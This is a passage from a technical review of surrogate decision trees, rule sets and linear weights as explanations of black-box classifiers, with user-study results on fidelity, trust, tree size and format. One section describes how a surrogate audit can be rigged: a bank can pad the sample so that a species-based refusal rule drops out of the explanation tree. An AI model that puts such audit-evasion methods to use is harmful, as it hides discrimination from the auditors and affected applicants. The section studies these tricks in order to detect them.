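| Surrogate with only the wanted features | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Hardly any students trusted the model after seeing the most faithful surrogate, but most did after seeing either of the two that hid race and gender. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% could be due to chance, but the difference between showing and hiding race and gender is far too large for that. The other six students could explore different surrogates, including ones that separated defendants by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but six people are too few to establish that exploring surrogates protects readers from being misled.

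*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) seems to contradict this result. It found that high-fidelity explanations could not trick people into trusting a bad classifier. But it defines fidelity as how truthfully an explanation represents the model, which is a stricter standard than matching the model's outputs, and the two surrogates that persuaded the law students would not meet it.

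Later work found that the choice of cases used to build the surrogate can also hide a feature. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends only to elves who earn more than ten coins, and never to ogres. They study CART, a standard algorithm that starts a tree with the question that best separates approvals from refusals. They prove that if the features are independent and applicants need a favourable value on every one, CART starts with the feature on which the fewest cases have a favourable value. In a sample where 60% are elves and 50% earn enough, the first question is therefore about salary. By filling the sample with elves, the bank can push the question about species down to the last level, where a limit on the tree's depth may remove it.

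Measuring fidelity on the bank's own sample would not expose the trick. Suppose 90% of the sample are elves, half of each group earn enough, and the tree has room only for the salary question. The tree mispredicts the network only for well-paid ogres, who make up 5% of the sample, so its fidelity is 95% overall but zero for them. As Wilhelm and Zweig point out, comparing the model's approval rates for the two groups would reveal the problem immediately. Partial discrimination is harder to spot. If the bank turned away only ogres with middling salaries, a tree built from equal numbers of elves and ogres would split on species first only if more than half the applicants had middling salaries.

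### How much inaccuracy readers can tolerate

The formula for prediction assumes that people copy the surrogate's output. They might do better if they can learn from an imperfect explanation, or worse if a few errors confuse them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this with another type of explanation. Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would put a curve in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve had a peak or a valley, and a highlight was meant to mark that stretch. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlight was in the right place. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

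| Correctness of the highlight | Mean accuracy | Difference from 100% group, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Prediction was clearly worse at 70% and 55%. The result for 85% is inconclusive, since it is compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points, so the study is not evidence that 85% is good enough. Accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%, probably because it was already close to the 50% that guessing would give.

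These percentages don't apply to trees. A highlight that is 85% correct is slightly out of place on every curve, whereas a tree with 85% fidelity gives the model's exact output on 85% of cases and a wrong one on the rest. Participants also had to work out the rule themselves, while a tree shows it. For someone who traces a tree correctly 95% of the time, the formula gives 95%, 82%, 68% and 55% at the same four levels of fidelity, a steady decline that begins as soon as fidelity falls below 100%.

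The participants' ratings are more relevant to trees. Hardly anyone in the 70% and 55% groups could predict the AI, yet 40% and 37% of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. People who read an unfaithful tree may also fail to notice the problem, particularly if they never see the model's real outputs, so researchers can't count on participants to report it.

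### Checks before anyone sees the surrogate

The held-out cases should resemble the ones people will face when they use the model. The researcher should calculate fidelity overall and separately for each output, each leaf, each relevant group of people, and the model's known errors. A second tree of the same size, trained on the true answers, provides a baseline. If it agrees with the model as often as the surrogate does, the surrogate's fidelity may come entirely from the shared data.

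To look for hidden features, the researcher can change one feature at a time, including features that don't appear in the tree, and run the model again. If changing only a defendant's race changes the model's output, a tree without race omits a feature that the model uses. This works even when features are closely correlated in the data, because the researcher creates the combinations that the data lack.

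Building the surrogate several times shows how much of it depends on chance. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared the splits at matching positions. On average, 52% were identical with 2,000 generated cases for each split, and 67% were with 20,000. An older method, born-again trees, reached only 22% and 25%. A split that disappears in half the repetitions is not reliable evidence of how the model works.

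A more demanding check is to plant a known flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the surrogate reveals it. To test GPT-6 Astra as an auditor, Liu and Yang made 24 flawed copies of their stroke models, for example by lowering the predicted risk for a small group of patients or reversing the effect of a risk factor. The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and missed only the weakest of the reversals. The same procedure would show how large a flaw has to be before a five-question tree reveals it.

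Finally, researchers need to check the cases they choose for the user study. If fidelity is 90% and they draw 20 cases at random, there is a 12% chance that the tree matches the model on all of them, and participants would never see a case where the tree misleads them. It is safer to include a planned number of mismatches and report the results for them separately.

Readers need to know about the mismatches too. A notice for the loan officers in the 1,000-case example might read:

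> This tree is a simplified copy of the system that decides applications. It gives the same answer as the system for 90 out of 100 applicants. When the system makes a mistake, the tree gives the same answer only 40 times out of 100. The system may also use information that the tree does not show.

Each leaf can show its own figure, and the bank can run both models on every application and show the officer a warning whenever they disagree. In a study, every group that sees a surrogate should get the same kind of notice, or the researcher will not know whether the tree or the notice made the difference. The wording should be specific. Lakkaraju and Bastani told all their participants that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of those who saw rules without race or gender were still willing to deploy the model.

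## Choosing the size of the tree and the length of the rules

A larger surrogate can often match the model on more cases, but it gives people more to read. The right size therefore depends on how well people read trees and rules of different sizes. Most experiments on this question used trees and rules that did not copy another model, but their results still apply to how people read a surrogate.

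### Early results on format and size

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared four ways of writing down a classifier: decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the output for each; trees with two-way splits; ordinary if-then rules; and oblique rules, which test a weighted combination of several features at once. Participants classified cases, checked whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. They answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use. The participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, according to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*

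In the same year, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of classifiers and say which was easier to understand. According to Piltaver and colleagues, three of the algorithms used in the study produced trees and three produced rules, and the students found the trees easier.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Allahyari and Lavesson's students had no tables to choose from and gave opinions, whereas the business students also had to find correct answers. The task may matter too. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, describe cognitive fit theory, an older idea that predicts tables help people look up single values and trees help them see relations in the data. Classifying one case is mostly looking up values, so tables should suit it better.

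Later researchers have cited Allahyari and Lavesson for opposite conclusions about model size. Piltaver and colleagues cite the study for a negative correlation between a classifier's complexity and how understandable people find it, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Both readings could be fair, since the correlation was clear in only one of the two data sets. The students also compared whole models from different algorithms, so a small model could differ from a large one in many ways besides size. For example, a short tree that contradicts what people know about the subject may seem harder to understand than a longer one that agrees with it.

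### Question depth and the number of leaves

Piltaver and colleagues separated size from other features by changing one property of a tree at a time. They used 11 trees with between 3 and 11 leaves, which sorted animals into seven classes such as mammals, birds and fish. Their survey had 98 questions. All 69 respondents answered the 30 questions on classifying an animal, and 52 finished the survey. Of these 52, 19 were experts with doctorates in data mining, 26 were informatics students who had taken at least an introductory data mining course, and seven were other IT specialists.

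Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | What respondents had to do | Everyone | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class the tree gives an animal | 97.6% | 99% | About 97% |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to get a different class | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement about a class | 96.0% | About equal | About equal |
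| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

Almost everyone could classify an animal, so a test that uses only this task can make any small tree look readable. The explain task is a form of counterfactual simulation, and students got about one answer in six wrong. In the discover task, a tree might send most birds to one leaf and a few to another, and respondents had to work out that the few were flightless. People did worst on this task, and an expert looking for strange rules in a surrogate has to read it in much the same way. The discover task came after the other three, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the result, though tiredness might.

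Piltaver and colleagues then asked which properties of a tree made the questions harder. The most important was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer. They compared classification questions that differed by one step in depth but used trees with the same number of leaves and branches at each split. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently, and only on nontrivial questions.

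This is because someone classifying a case follows one path and can ignore the rest of the tree. An applicant to the invented bank who has a good income and low debts reaches "approve" after two tests, and would still do so if the other side of the tree had 20 more leaves. The advantage of question depth over leaf count shrank in the validate and discover tasks, which require people to look at more of the tree.

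Neither property had a clear effect on accuracy. In classification, people made few mistakes, and these seemed random. In the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall as questions got deeper, but the trend was not statistically significant with 52 participants. The study is good evidence that deeper questions take longer, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how many more mistakes they cause.

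When respondents rated the difficulty of whole trees, the number of leaves mattered most. Across the 11 trees, its correlation with the average rating was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for depth. This fits the results for single questions, because a person rating a whole tree has no particular path to follow. But a researcher who asks people how easy a tree looks may cut leaves that hardly affect its everyday use.

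Respondents also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the two were equally easy to understand and 3 meant the second was much easier. On average, they rated a tree with 4 leaves 1.92 points easier than one with 10. They rated a drawn tree 2.31 points easier than a plain-text version of the same tree, and a tree with meaningful names for features and classes 1.54 points easier than one with meaningless names. Each result comes from a single question about preference, and respondents had used the drawn style throughout the survey, which probably made them favour it. Still, when people find a tree difficult, drawing it better is a better first step than removing leaves that may be needed for fidelity.

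Respondents also took longer to check negated statements and made more mistakes with them. Negation had a larger effect than depth, leaves or branching, so "Paid on time for two years?" is probably a better test to put in a tree than "No missed payment in the past two years?"

These results apply to small trees and to people with some training in computing. The subject, animals, was also familiar, so some respondents may have answered from what they already knew. A loan officer reading about how a network treats debts has less relevant knowledge to draw on, and some of it may conflict with the tree.

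### Two trees with the same number of leaves

The invented loan tree has six leaves, two at depth 2 and four at depth 3. Suppose another tree also has six leaves but forms a chain, in which each test either gives an output or leads to the next test. Its leaves are at depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. If *w* is the share of applicants who reach a leaf and *d* is its depth, then

average path length = sum of *w* × *d* over all leaves

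Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure of this form, in which the weights can reflect the number of cases at each leaf or the importance of its class. Suppose the shares of applicants at the six leaves are 50%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 3% and 2% for the two loan trees. The measure's value then depends on which leaves get the large shares.

| | Loan tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 6 | 6 |
| Deepest leaf | 3 | 5 |
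| Sum of leaf depths | 16 | 20 |
| Average path, equal shares at every leaf | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Average path, largest shares at the shallowest leaves | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Average path, largest shares at the deepest leaves | 2.95 | 4.48 |

The chain and the loan tree are equally complex by leaf count, but the chain is more complex by the sum of leaf depths. The chain is still quicker to use on average if half the applicants get their answer from the first test. If most applicants reach the bottom, it takes about one and a half times as many tests as the loan tree.

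The average number of tests can hide long paths in the cases that matter most. In the chain, an officer might decide routine applications after one test but need all five for unusual ones, where the network may be more likely to go wrong. The researcher should therefore also calculate the average for the network's known errors. This doesn't require participants, because a computer can count the tests for every held-out case.

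Shares from the training data are adequate for calculating the average path length only if the bank's applicants resemble those in the data. If the bank starts to receive more applications from people who have just changed jobs, the average path can get longer even if the tree stays the same.

### Removing tests that do not affect the output

Some tests can be removed from a tree without any loss of fidelity. Keller and colleagues compared two trees that gave the same output for every possible case. The task was to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint as hostile or not, using three yes-or-no features: whether the vehicle held several people, whether it was slowing down or stopping, and whether there was any other sign of a threat.

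The complete tree required all three questions and had eight leaves. The shorter one was a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a chain in which every question can end the decision. A vehicle with several occupants counted as not hostile. A lone driver who did not slow down counted as hostile, and only a lone driver who slowed down required the third question. This tree had four leaves and required an average of 1.75 questions across the eight combinations of answers, instead of 3. A third group used a table that listed the risk for each of the eight combinations, and had to treat any vehicle with a risk above 50% as hostile.

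The 186 participants, nearly all without military experience, had three minutes to learn their tree or table. They then applied it from memory to vehicles in video clips, with feedback, until they had classified each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row. The vehicles reached the checkpoint in about 17 to 28 seconds, so participants had to decide quickly. Later, without warning, they had to reproduce the tree or table.

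| | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of trials to learn it | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median total time spent on feedback | 136 seconds | 198 seconds | 227 seconds |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| People who reproduced it perfectly | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The shorter tree did better on every measure. The abstract describes all the effects as large, but the differences between the two trees were small or medium by the paper's own statistics. The error rates, for example, differed by 2.5 percentage points. The shorter tree had fewer leaves and shorter paths, so the experiment can't show which of these differences helped.

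Participants who had the longer versions sometimes shortened them. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the risk table reported following a single rule instead, which was to treat the vehicle as hostile if the driver was alone and at least one other sign pointed to a threat. Only one user of the fast-and-frugal tree did so. If readers of a surrogate make up shortcuts like this, some will be wrong. Researchers can find these shortcuts by asking people afterwards how they decided.

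Learning algorithms often leave redundant tests in a tree. For example, an algorithm may add a split because refusal is more likely on one side, even though both leaves give "refuse". Merging them shortens the path without changing any output. The reader loses only the difference in likelihood, which matters if the tree displays it.

Most cuts remove more than redundant tests and change the surrogate's output for some cases, so the researcher has to measure fidelity again. Keller and colleagues deliberately kept accuracy equal to isolate the effect of the tree's form, so their experiment can't show how much fidelity is worth giving up for a shorter tree.

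### Lines and new concepts in rule sets

The most detailed evidence on rule sets comes from two studies by the same group at Harvard and Google. In the larger one, Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. Three experiments were about the aliens' food and three were about their medicines. The researchers wrote all the rules by hand to control their length and structure.

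Participants had to answer a set of practice questions correctly, and those who failed got a second set. Most did not pass, and a few others took more than five minutes on one question, which left 367 people in the analysis. The results therefore describe people who had already shown they could use a rule set.

One pair of experiments varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). A second pair varied how many new concepts the rules introduced (1, 3 or 5), and a third varied how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times). A new concept is a named combination of conditions that other rules then use. In the bank's case, a rule set might introduce one like this:

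- An applicant is *overstretched* if debts are above 40% of income or the applicant missed a payment in the past two years.
- If the applicant is overstretched and the loan is above 10,000, refuse.

The alternative is to write the combination out wherever it is needed:

- If debts are above 40% of income or the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, and the loan is above 10,000, refuse.

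Lage and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much time each kind of complexity added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rule set | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
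| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

New concepts, and naming them, had statistically significant effects for both food and medicines, while repetition had no significant effect for either. For lines and output terms, the preprint's text reports the significant effects in the food experiments, but the p-values in its table place them in the medicine experiments. For lines, the p-values are 0.00001 for medicines and 0.003 for food, and only the first remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The estimates are close, so the mistake matters little for design, but it is best to give the numbers when citing the result.

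Adding a concept burdened participants more than adding a line, partly because they had to work through every new concept to reach the answer but could scan the lines for the one that applied. In a tree, the new concepts would be extra tests on the reader's path, and the new lines would be extra leaves elsewhere. The result therefore agrees with Piltaver and colleagues' finding that the steps a reader has to take matter more than the amount on the page.

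Naming a concept slowed people down even though it made the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers may have lost time because they had to find two lines instead of one, and that familiarity with the concept might change the result. The concepts in these experiments were arbitrary. For example, one rule in an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), defined "windy" as an alien checking the news or coughing. Lage and colleagues also cite research in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. A loan officer who already uses the word "overstretched" might therefore read the named version faster, which a short pilot could test.

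None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, but people may not read ten lines as accurately as two when time is short. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no time limit, so people could take longer over a difficult rule set. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits. If loan officers have half a minute for each application, rules that take longer to read can lead to mistakes, so a study of their work should give participants the same half minute.

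The type of question did affect accuracy. People made significantly more mistakes on counterfactual questions than in forward simulation in most of the experiments, and they took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. In Piltaver and colleagues' study, too, people had more trouble saying what would change an output (the explain task) than reading it off. A rule set that is short enough for people to predict outputs may therefore be too long to use when advising a refused applicant on what to change.

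In the earlier study, Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people, analysed data from 452, and tested only verification. Each extra line slowed people by 3.8 seconds for food and 3.3 seconds for medicines, about three times as much as in the later study. Accuracy fell slightly with length, and the trend for medicines remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With five new concepts instead of one, people were slower but, if anything, more accurate, possibly because the harder task made them concentrate.

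Two similar studies by the same group thus differed threefold in how much time each extra line added. Both found that new concepts added more time than extra lines and that repetition mattered less. A designer can use that ranking but has to measure the number of seconds in a pilot with the intended rules and readers.

Developers often try to keep rules from overlapping. Because repetition slows readers only a little, Lage and colleagues suggest putting more of that effort into limiting length and new concepts. But readers still need to know the tie-breaker when overlapping rules disagree, and reading times don't capture that difficulty.

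### Choosing tests that mean something to the reader

Two surrogates of the same size and fidelity can use different tests, and some tests are easier to understand than others. Confalonieri and colleagues therefore changed Trepan to use an ontology, a map of the concepts in a field and how they relate, and to prefer splits on features that stand for more general concepts. In a user study with trees about finance and medicine, people understood these trees better than the ones from standard Trepan. Preferring certain features can reduce fidelity, so the researcher should compare the two trees on held-out cases before choosing the one built with the ontology.

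Showing people a rule can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, studied people learning to play simple two-person games, some with the help of machine-learned rules. They proposed that to be helpful, a rule has to fall within a "cognitive window", which means that it is simple enough for a person to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than working out the answer without it. People given a rule inside the window did better than people who taught themselves, and people given a rule outside it did worse.

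The experiment measured how well people learned to play, not how well they predict a black-box model, but the second limit is still a useful check on a surrogate. Experienced loan officers may already predict most of the network's outputs at a glance. Having to go through a tree's five tests for each applicant could slow them down, or they could misread the tree and abandon a good guess. A study would need a comparison group without the tree to detect this, because comparing a small tree with a large one would not reveal it.

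### The appeal to "seven plus or minus two"

People who set a limit on leaves or rules often cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. According to Lage and colleagues, the paper argues that a person can hold about seven items in working memory at once. They cite it as a reason to expect some limit on the size of an explanation, but add that only experiments can show what that limit is.

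Someone tracing a path through a tree on a screen has to remember only the case and their place in the tree. They can look at each test when they reach it, so the whole tree does not have to fit in working memory. This is why people in Lage and colleagues' experiments could use ten lines of rules without a measurable loss of accuracy. The memory limit matters more when people can't see the tree, as when an officer has to apply it after a training course.

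Whether a model has about seven items predicts little about how well people can reproduce it. Keller and colleagues' complete tree and risk table each had eight entries, within the range of five to nine, but 79% of people reproduced the tree perfectly and only 48% the table. The number of items also depends on how the reader groups them. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to someone who reads them one by one and three to someone who recognises the names of American agencies. Similarly, a reader who sees "high debts and a missed payment" as one familiar kind of applicant may remember it as one item, while a newcomer may need two.

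The number of leaves or rules is still a reasonable way to describe a surrogate, and people's ratings of the small trees in Piltaver and colleagues' survey followed it closely. But the number is poor evidence that a tree is readable. For example, Trepan's limit of 15 internal nodes allows a tree with 16 leaves if every split is two-way. No tree in the survey had that many leaves, so we can't tell from its results whether people would read such a tree well.

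### Setting the size for a particular study

The researcher can choose a size by building surrogates of several sizes and testing each in a small pilot. As a tree grows, its fidelity, φ, tends to rise, while the probability that people trace it correctly, s, tends to fall. The formula for correct prediction combines the two. The figures below are invented.

| Leaves | Fidelity (φ) | Correct tracing (s) | Correct predictions of the model |
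|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 98% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 86.8% |
| 20 | 92% | 90% | 83.6% |

Here the middle tree is best. The largest one matches the network most often, but people make too many mistakes with it. Among small trees, the one with the highest fidelity will often be best, because people rarely make mistakes tracing them. In Piltaver and colleagues' survey, respondents classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time using trees with up to 11 leaves. If officers read trees that accurately, going from 5 leaves to 10 is worthwhile even for a modest gain in fidelity.

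The answer can change with the task. If officers have to tell refused applicants what to do differently, the pilot should measure s on counterfactual questions, which people find harder, and φ on the changed cases. If people are looking for strange rules, they have to read the whole tree, so the number of leaves should count for more than the average path length.

Detecting differences this small also requires a large pilot. With 20 people answering 20 questions each, an estimate of 96% for s has a margin of error of about two percentage points if all 400 answers are independent. The margin is usually larger, because answers from the same person tend to be correlated. A pilot of this size is enough to rule out a tree that is much too large, but not to choose reliably between 9 leaves and 11.

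The questions in the main study should cover different depths. If the researcher draws cases at random from the chain in which half the applicants leave at the first test, about half the questions will involve a single test, and nearly everyone will get those right. Participants could then have a high average score even if they did badly on the long paths. It is better to include a planned number of cases from each depth, report the score for each depth separately, and weight the scores by the share of real applicants at that depth to estimate performance at work. A paper should also report the number of leaves, the average path length and the time limit, so that readers can tell whether its result applies to a tree like theirs.

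## Choosing between trees, rules, weights and text

A surrogate of the right size can still be a tree, a set of rules, or a list of weights, one for each feature. To use the weights, the reader multiplies each one by the feature's value and adds up the results. A program can also turn any of these formats into sentences. Researchers have compared the formats directly, and the best one varied with the data and the task.

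### How a list of weights works

In a linear surrogate, the reader multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose the bank's network had this surrogate, where a total above zero means "approve":

score = 2 × income in ten-thousands − 0.3 × debts as a percentage of income + years in current job

An applicant who earns 52,000, has debts worth 45% of that income and started the job two years ago scores 10.4 − 13.5 + 2 = −1.1, so the output is "refuse".

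Adding up the weights takes more arithmetic than following a path through a tree, but it also shows how close the applicant came. The applicant could make up the missing 1.1 by staying in the job a little over a year longer, cutting debts by about four percentage points, or earning about 5,500 more. But the weights can't make a feature count for only some applicants. The loan tree considers debts only for people who earn at least 40,000, while the sum subtracts 0.3 for each percentage point of debt, whoever the applicant is.

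### Trees and weights for the same networks

The most detailed comparison of trees and weights is the main study by Rawshan and colleagues, in which 340 people predicted how networks would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. The wine network was right on 85.0% of test cases and the mushroom network on 78.2%. One group saw surrogate trees, another saw the weights of linear surrogates, and a third, the hybrid group, saw one or the other at random on each trial. The trees had a depth of two or three, and the linear surrogates had three or six nonzero weights. Size had no significant effect, so the analysis combined the different sizes.

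Each participant first did 40 trials of forward simulation and saw the network's actual output after each one. They then did 40 trials of counterfactual simulation, changing the value of one feature to get a different output. The explanation was on the screen for only some of the trials. The paper reports 27,600 trials in total, although 340 people doing 80 trials each makes 27,200.

The researchers chose the cases so that the network gave each output half the time, which means that guessing would score 50% in forward simulation. They also made sure that each surrogate matched the network on 90% of the cases. The main forward simulation results were:

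| | Tree visible | Tree hidden | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | No significant change |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | No significant change | 72.3% |

With mushrooms, people predicted the network much better from a visible tree than from visible weights. With wine, the clear difference appeared when the explanation was hidden, and the weights group did better than the tree group. Hiding the explanation lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points in the tree group but made no significant difference in the weights or hybrid groups. Rawshan and colleagues reported only pairwise differences with a p-value below 0.005, so hiding the explanation may still have had a modest effect in those two groups.

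They give two likely reasons for the tree's advantage with mushrooms. The relationships in the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. The study can't separate these effects, and with only two data sets, any other difference between wines and mushrooms could also have contributed.

Fixing the match at 90% allowed a fair comparison of how well people use each format. But it also removed one of the main practical reasons to prefer a format, that it may copy the network better. On ordinary cases, a linear surrogate of a very nonlinear network would probably match it less often than a tree would, so people's predictions would be less accurate.

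Even when they could see the tree, people scored well below the 90% they would have got by always giving its answer. If they were equally likely to misread the tree whether or not it matched the model, the formula for correct prediction implies that they traced the mushroom tree correctly about 86% of the time and the wine tree about 81%. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents scored 97.6%, but they had training in computing and were classifying familiar animals. Rawshan and colleagues recruited members of the public online and had already excluded 300 people who failed questions about the screen and the explanations. A bank that gives a tree to untrained staff should therefore expect more misreadings than the survey of computing specialists suggests.

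Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people absorb weights more easily than rules. The feedback may also have helped, because participants could learn from it which features mattered without using the weights. No group got feedback without an explanation, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the group with trees got the same feedback and scored only 63.9% on wine when the tree was hidden, so feedback alone probably doesn't explain why the group with weights scored 72.3%.

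### How people read a tree, step by step

Rawshan and colleagues asked the 24 students in their preliminary study to think aloud, to find out what people do with each format. In forward simulation, students who could see the tree read it from the top, one test at a time. One student noted that a wine's alcohol, at 13%, was above the threshold of 11, then that its "vinegar taint" (acetic acid) was below 0.56 and its sulphates were above 0.5, which led to "Type 2".

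When the tree was hidden, students tried to follow the same path from memory, so they had to remember the order of the features and the threshold for each. Some forgot which feature came next. Another remembered a threshold from the wrong place in the tree and compared the value with 0.56 instead of 0.72.

The number of things to remember helps explain why hiding the tree hurt performance so much. A path with three tests has three features, three thresholds, three branches and one output, which makes ten items. If a person has an independent 95% chance of remembering each item, the chance of remembering all ten is about 60%. A mistake does not always lead to the wrong output, but it can send the reader down the wrong branch with no way of noticing. With weights, someone who forgets one feature can still get the right output if the other features strongly favor it.

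In counterfactual simulation, students used three strategies with trees. The loan tree shows how each one works for the refused applicant.

Some students changed the feature in the tree's first test, at the root. This is easy to remember because the first test is the same for every case, but it moves the case to the other side of the tree, where the output might not change. For the refused applicant, it would mean earning *less* than 40,000. The tree does approve such applicants if they have missed no payments and want at most 10,000, but it would be absurd to advise someone to earn less to get approved.

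Others followed the path to the end and changed the feature in the last test, which here means reaching five years in the job. This usually works because the two branches of a last test tend to have opposite outputs. It can fail when the other branch leads to a further test. For example, if an approved applicant with a good income and low debts took on more debt, the tree would then test time in the job, and the output might still be "approve".

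The third strategy was to repeat a change from an earlier trial without checking whether it suited the new case. One student increased the alcohol again. This takes almost no effort, but the old change may not cross a threshold on the new path.

To estimate how often people used each strategy, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model that simulates a person choosing between strategies by weighing the chance of being right against the time needed, and fitted it to each participant's answers. By this estimate, people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of counterfactual trials. To test whether people understand the tree, a researcher should therefore vary the cases enough that one memorised change can't solve many of them.

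### How people read weights

Some students with weights estimated the products and added up the largest ones. Others judged the overall balance without arithmetic, using the bars that showed whether each value was high or low and their memory of which features pushed towards each output. Both approaches were error-prone when the total was close to zero, because a rough estimate can easily have the wrong sign.

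CoXAM found that the better strategy depended on the data. When people could see the weights, judging by the bars gave 75.5% accuracy on the wine data, and rough arithmetic gave 48.6%. On the mushroom data, the bars gave 49.4% and rough arithmetic gave 64.6%. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that mental arithmetic was harder on the wine data because the numbers were larger. The tutorial in a study with weights can therefore affect the result, since it may teach people a strategy that works badly on that study's data.

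In counterfactual simulation, people who saw the weights could work backwards from the total, as in the example of the 1.1 missing points, or adjust an influential feature until the prediction seemed likely to change. When the weights were hidden, students gave up on the first method but could still use the second.

### Changes that work on the surrogate and fail on the network

Participants did much worse in counterfactual than in forward simulation. On wine, people with weights changed the network's output in 43.6% of trials and people with trees in 26.8%. On mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. Forward and counterfactual scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing is right half the time in forward simulation, whereas a counterfactual answer requires choosing a suitable feature and changing it enough. Participants also always did forward simulation first. But Lage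 and colleagues and Piltaver and colleagues found that people had more trouble working out what would change an output than what the output was, so counterfactual simulation is probably harder.

The tree's poor result on wine does not seem to be mainly a reading problem. CoXAM's simulated answers can be marked twice, once against the surrogate and once against the network. With the explanation in view, the results were:

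| Strategy | Wine: surrogate's output changed | Wine: network's output changed | Mushrooms: surrogate's output changed | Mushrooms: network's output changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: cross a threshold | 61.3% | 33.2% | 69.4% | 49.0% |
| Weights: calculate backwards | 57.0% | 47.3% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Weights: judge by the bars | 55.8% | 50.3% | 71.4% | 44.9% |
| Either: repeat an earlier change | 31.4% | 20.9% | 43.0% | 32.7% |

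In simulated answers on the wine data, users who crossed a threshold in the tree changed the surrogate's output slightly more often than users who relied on the weights, but they changed the network's output much less often. The tree's thresholds seem to have been in the wrong places for the wine network, even though the tree and network agreed on 90% of the original cases. CoXAM's simulations matched people's counterfactual accuracy less closely than their forward accuracy (typical errors of 5.5 and 1.8 percentage points), but the pattern on wine is large enough to take seriously.

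The instructions probably made matters worse. In the preliminary study, on which the main trials were modeled, students had to change the chosen feature as little as possible. Someone with a tree can move the value just past the displayed threshold, but if the network's own threshold is slightly further on, the output stays the same. People with trees did make smaller changes than the others, and in CoXAM's simulations, larger changes worked more often.

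A refused applicant at the bank who does exactly what the tree requires could therefore be refused again. Before choosing a tree for this purpose, the researcher can move a few hundred cases just past each threshold and run the network on them. If the output often doesn't change, the tree needs different thresholds, or the changes recommended in the display should go well beyond them.

### What the earlier comparisons add

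*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks with one hidden layer of three nodes. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Participants saw the deployed model itself rather than a surrogate, and its features had names like *a* and *b* so that they couldn't use outside knowledge.

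The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930, leaving out those who failed a simple addition or admitted that they had not fully tried. Each person used one model of each type. For the regression and the network, people followed a worksheet that set out every multiplication and addition. After working out the output for one case, they had to say what it would be if one value changed slightly, without a new worksheet. Someone guessing would have a 50% chance of getting either question right and a 25% chance of getting both right.

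| | First case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

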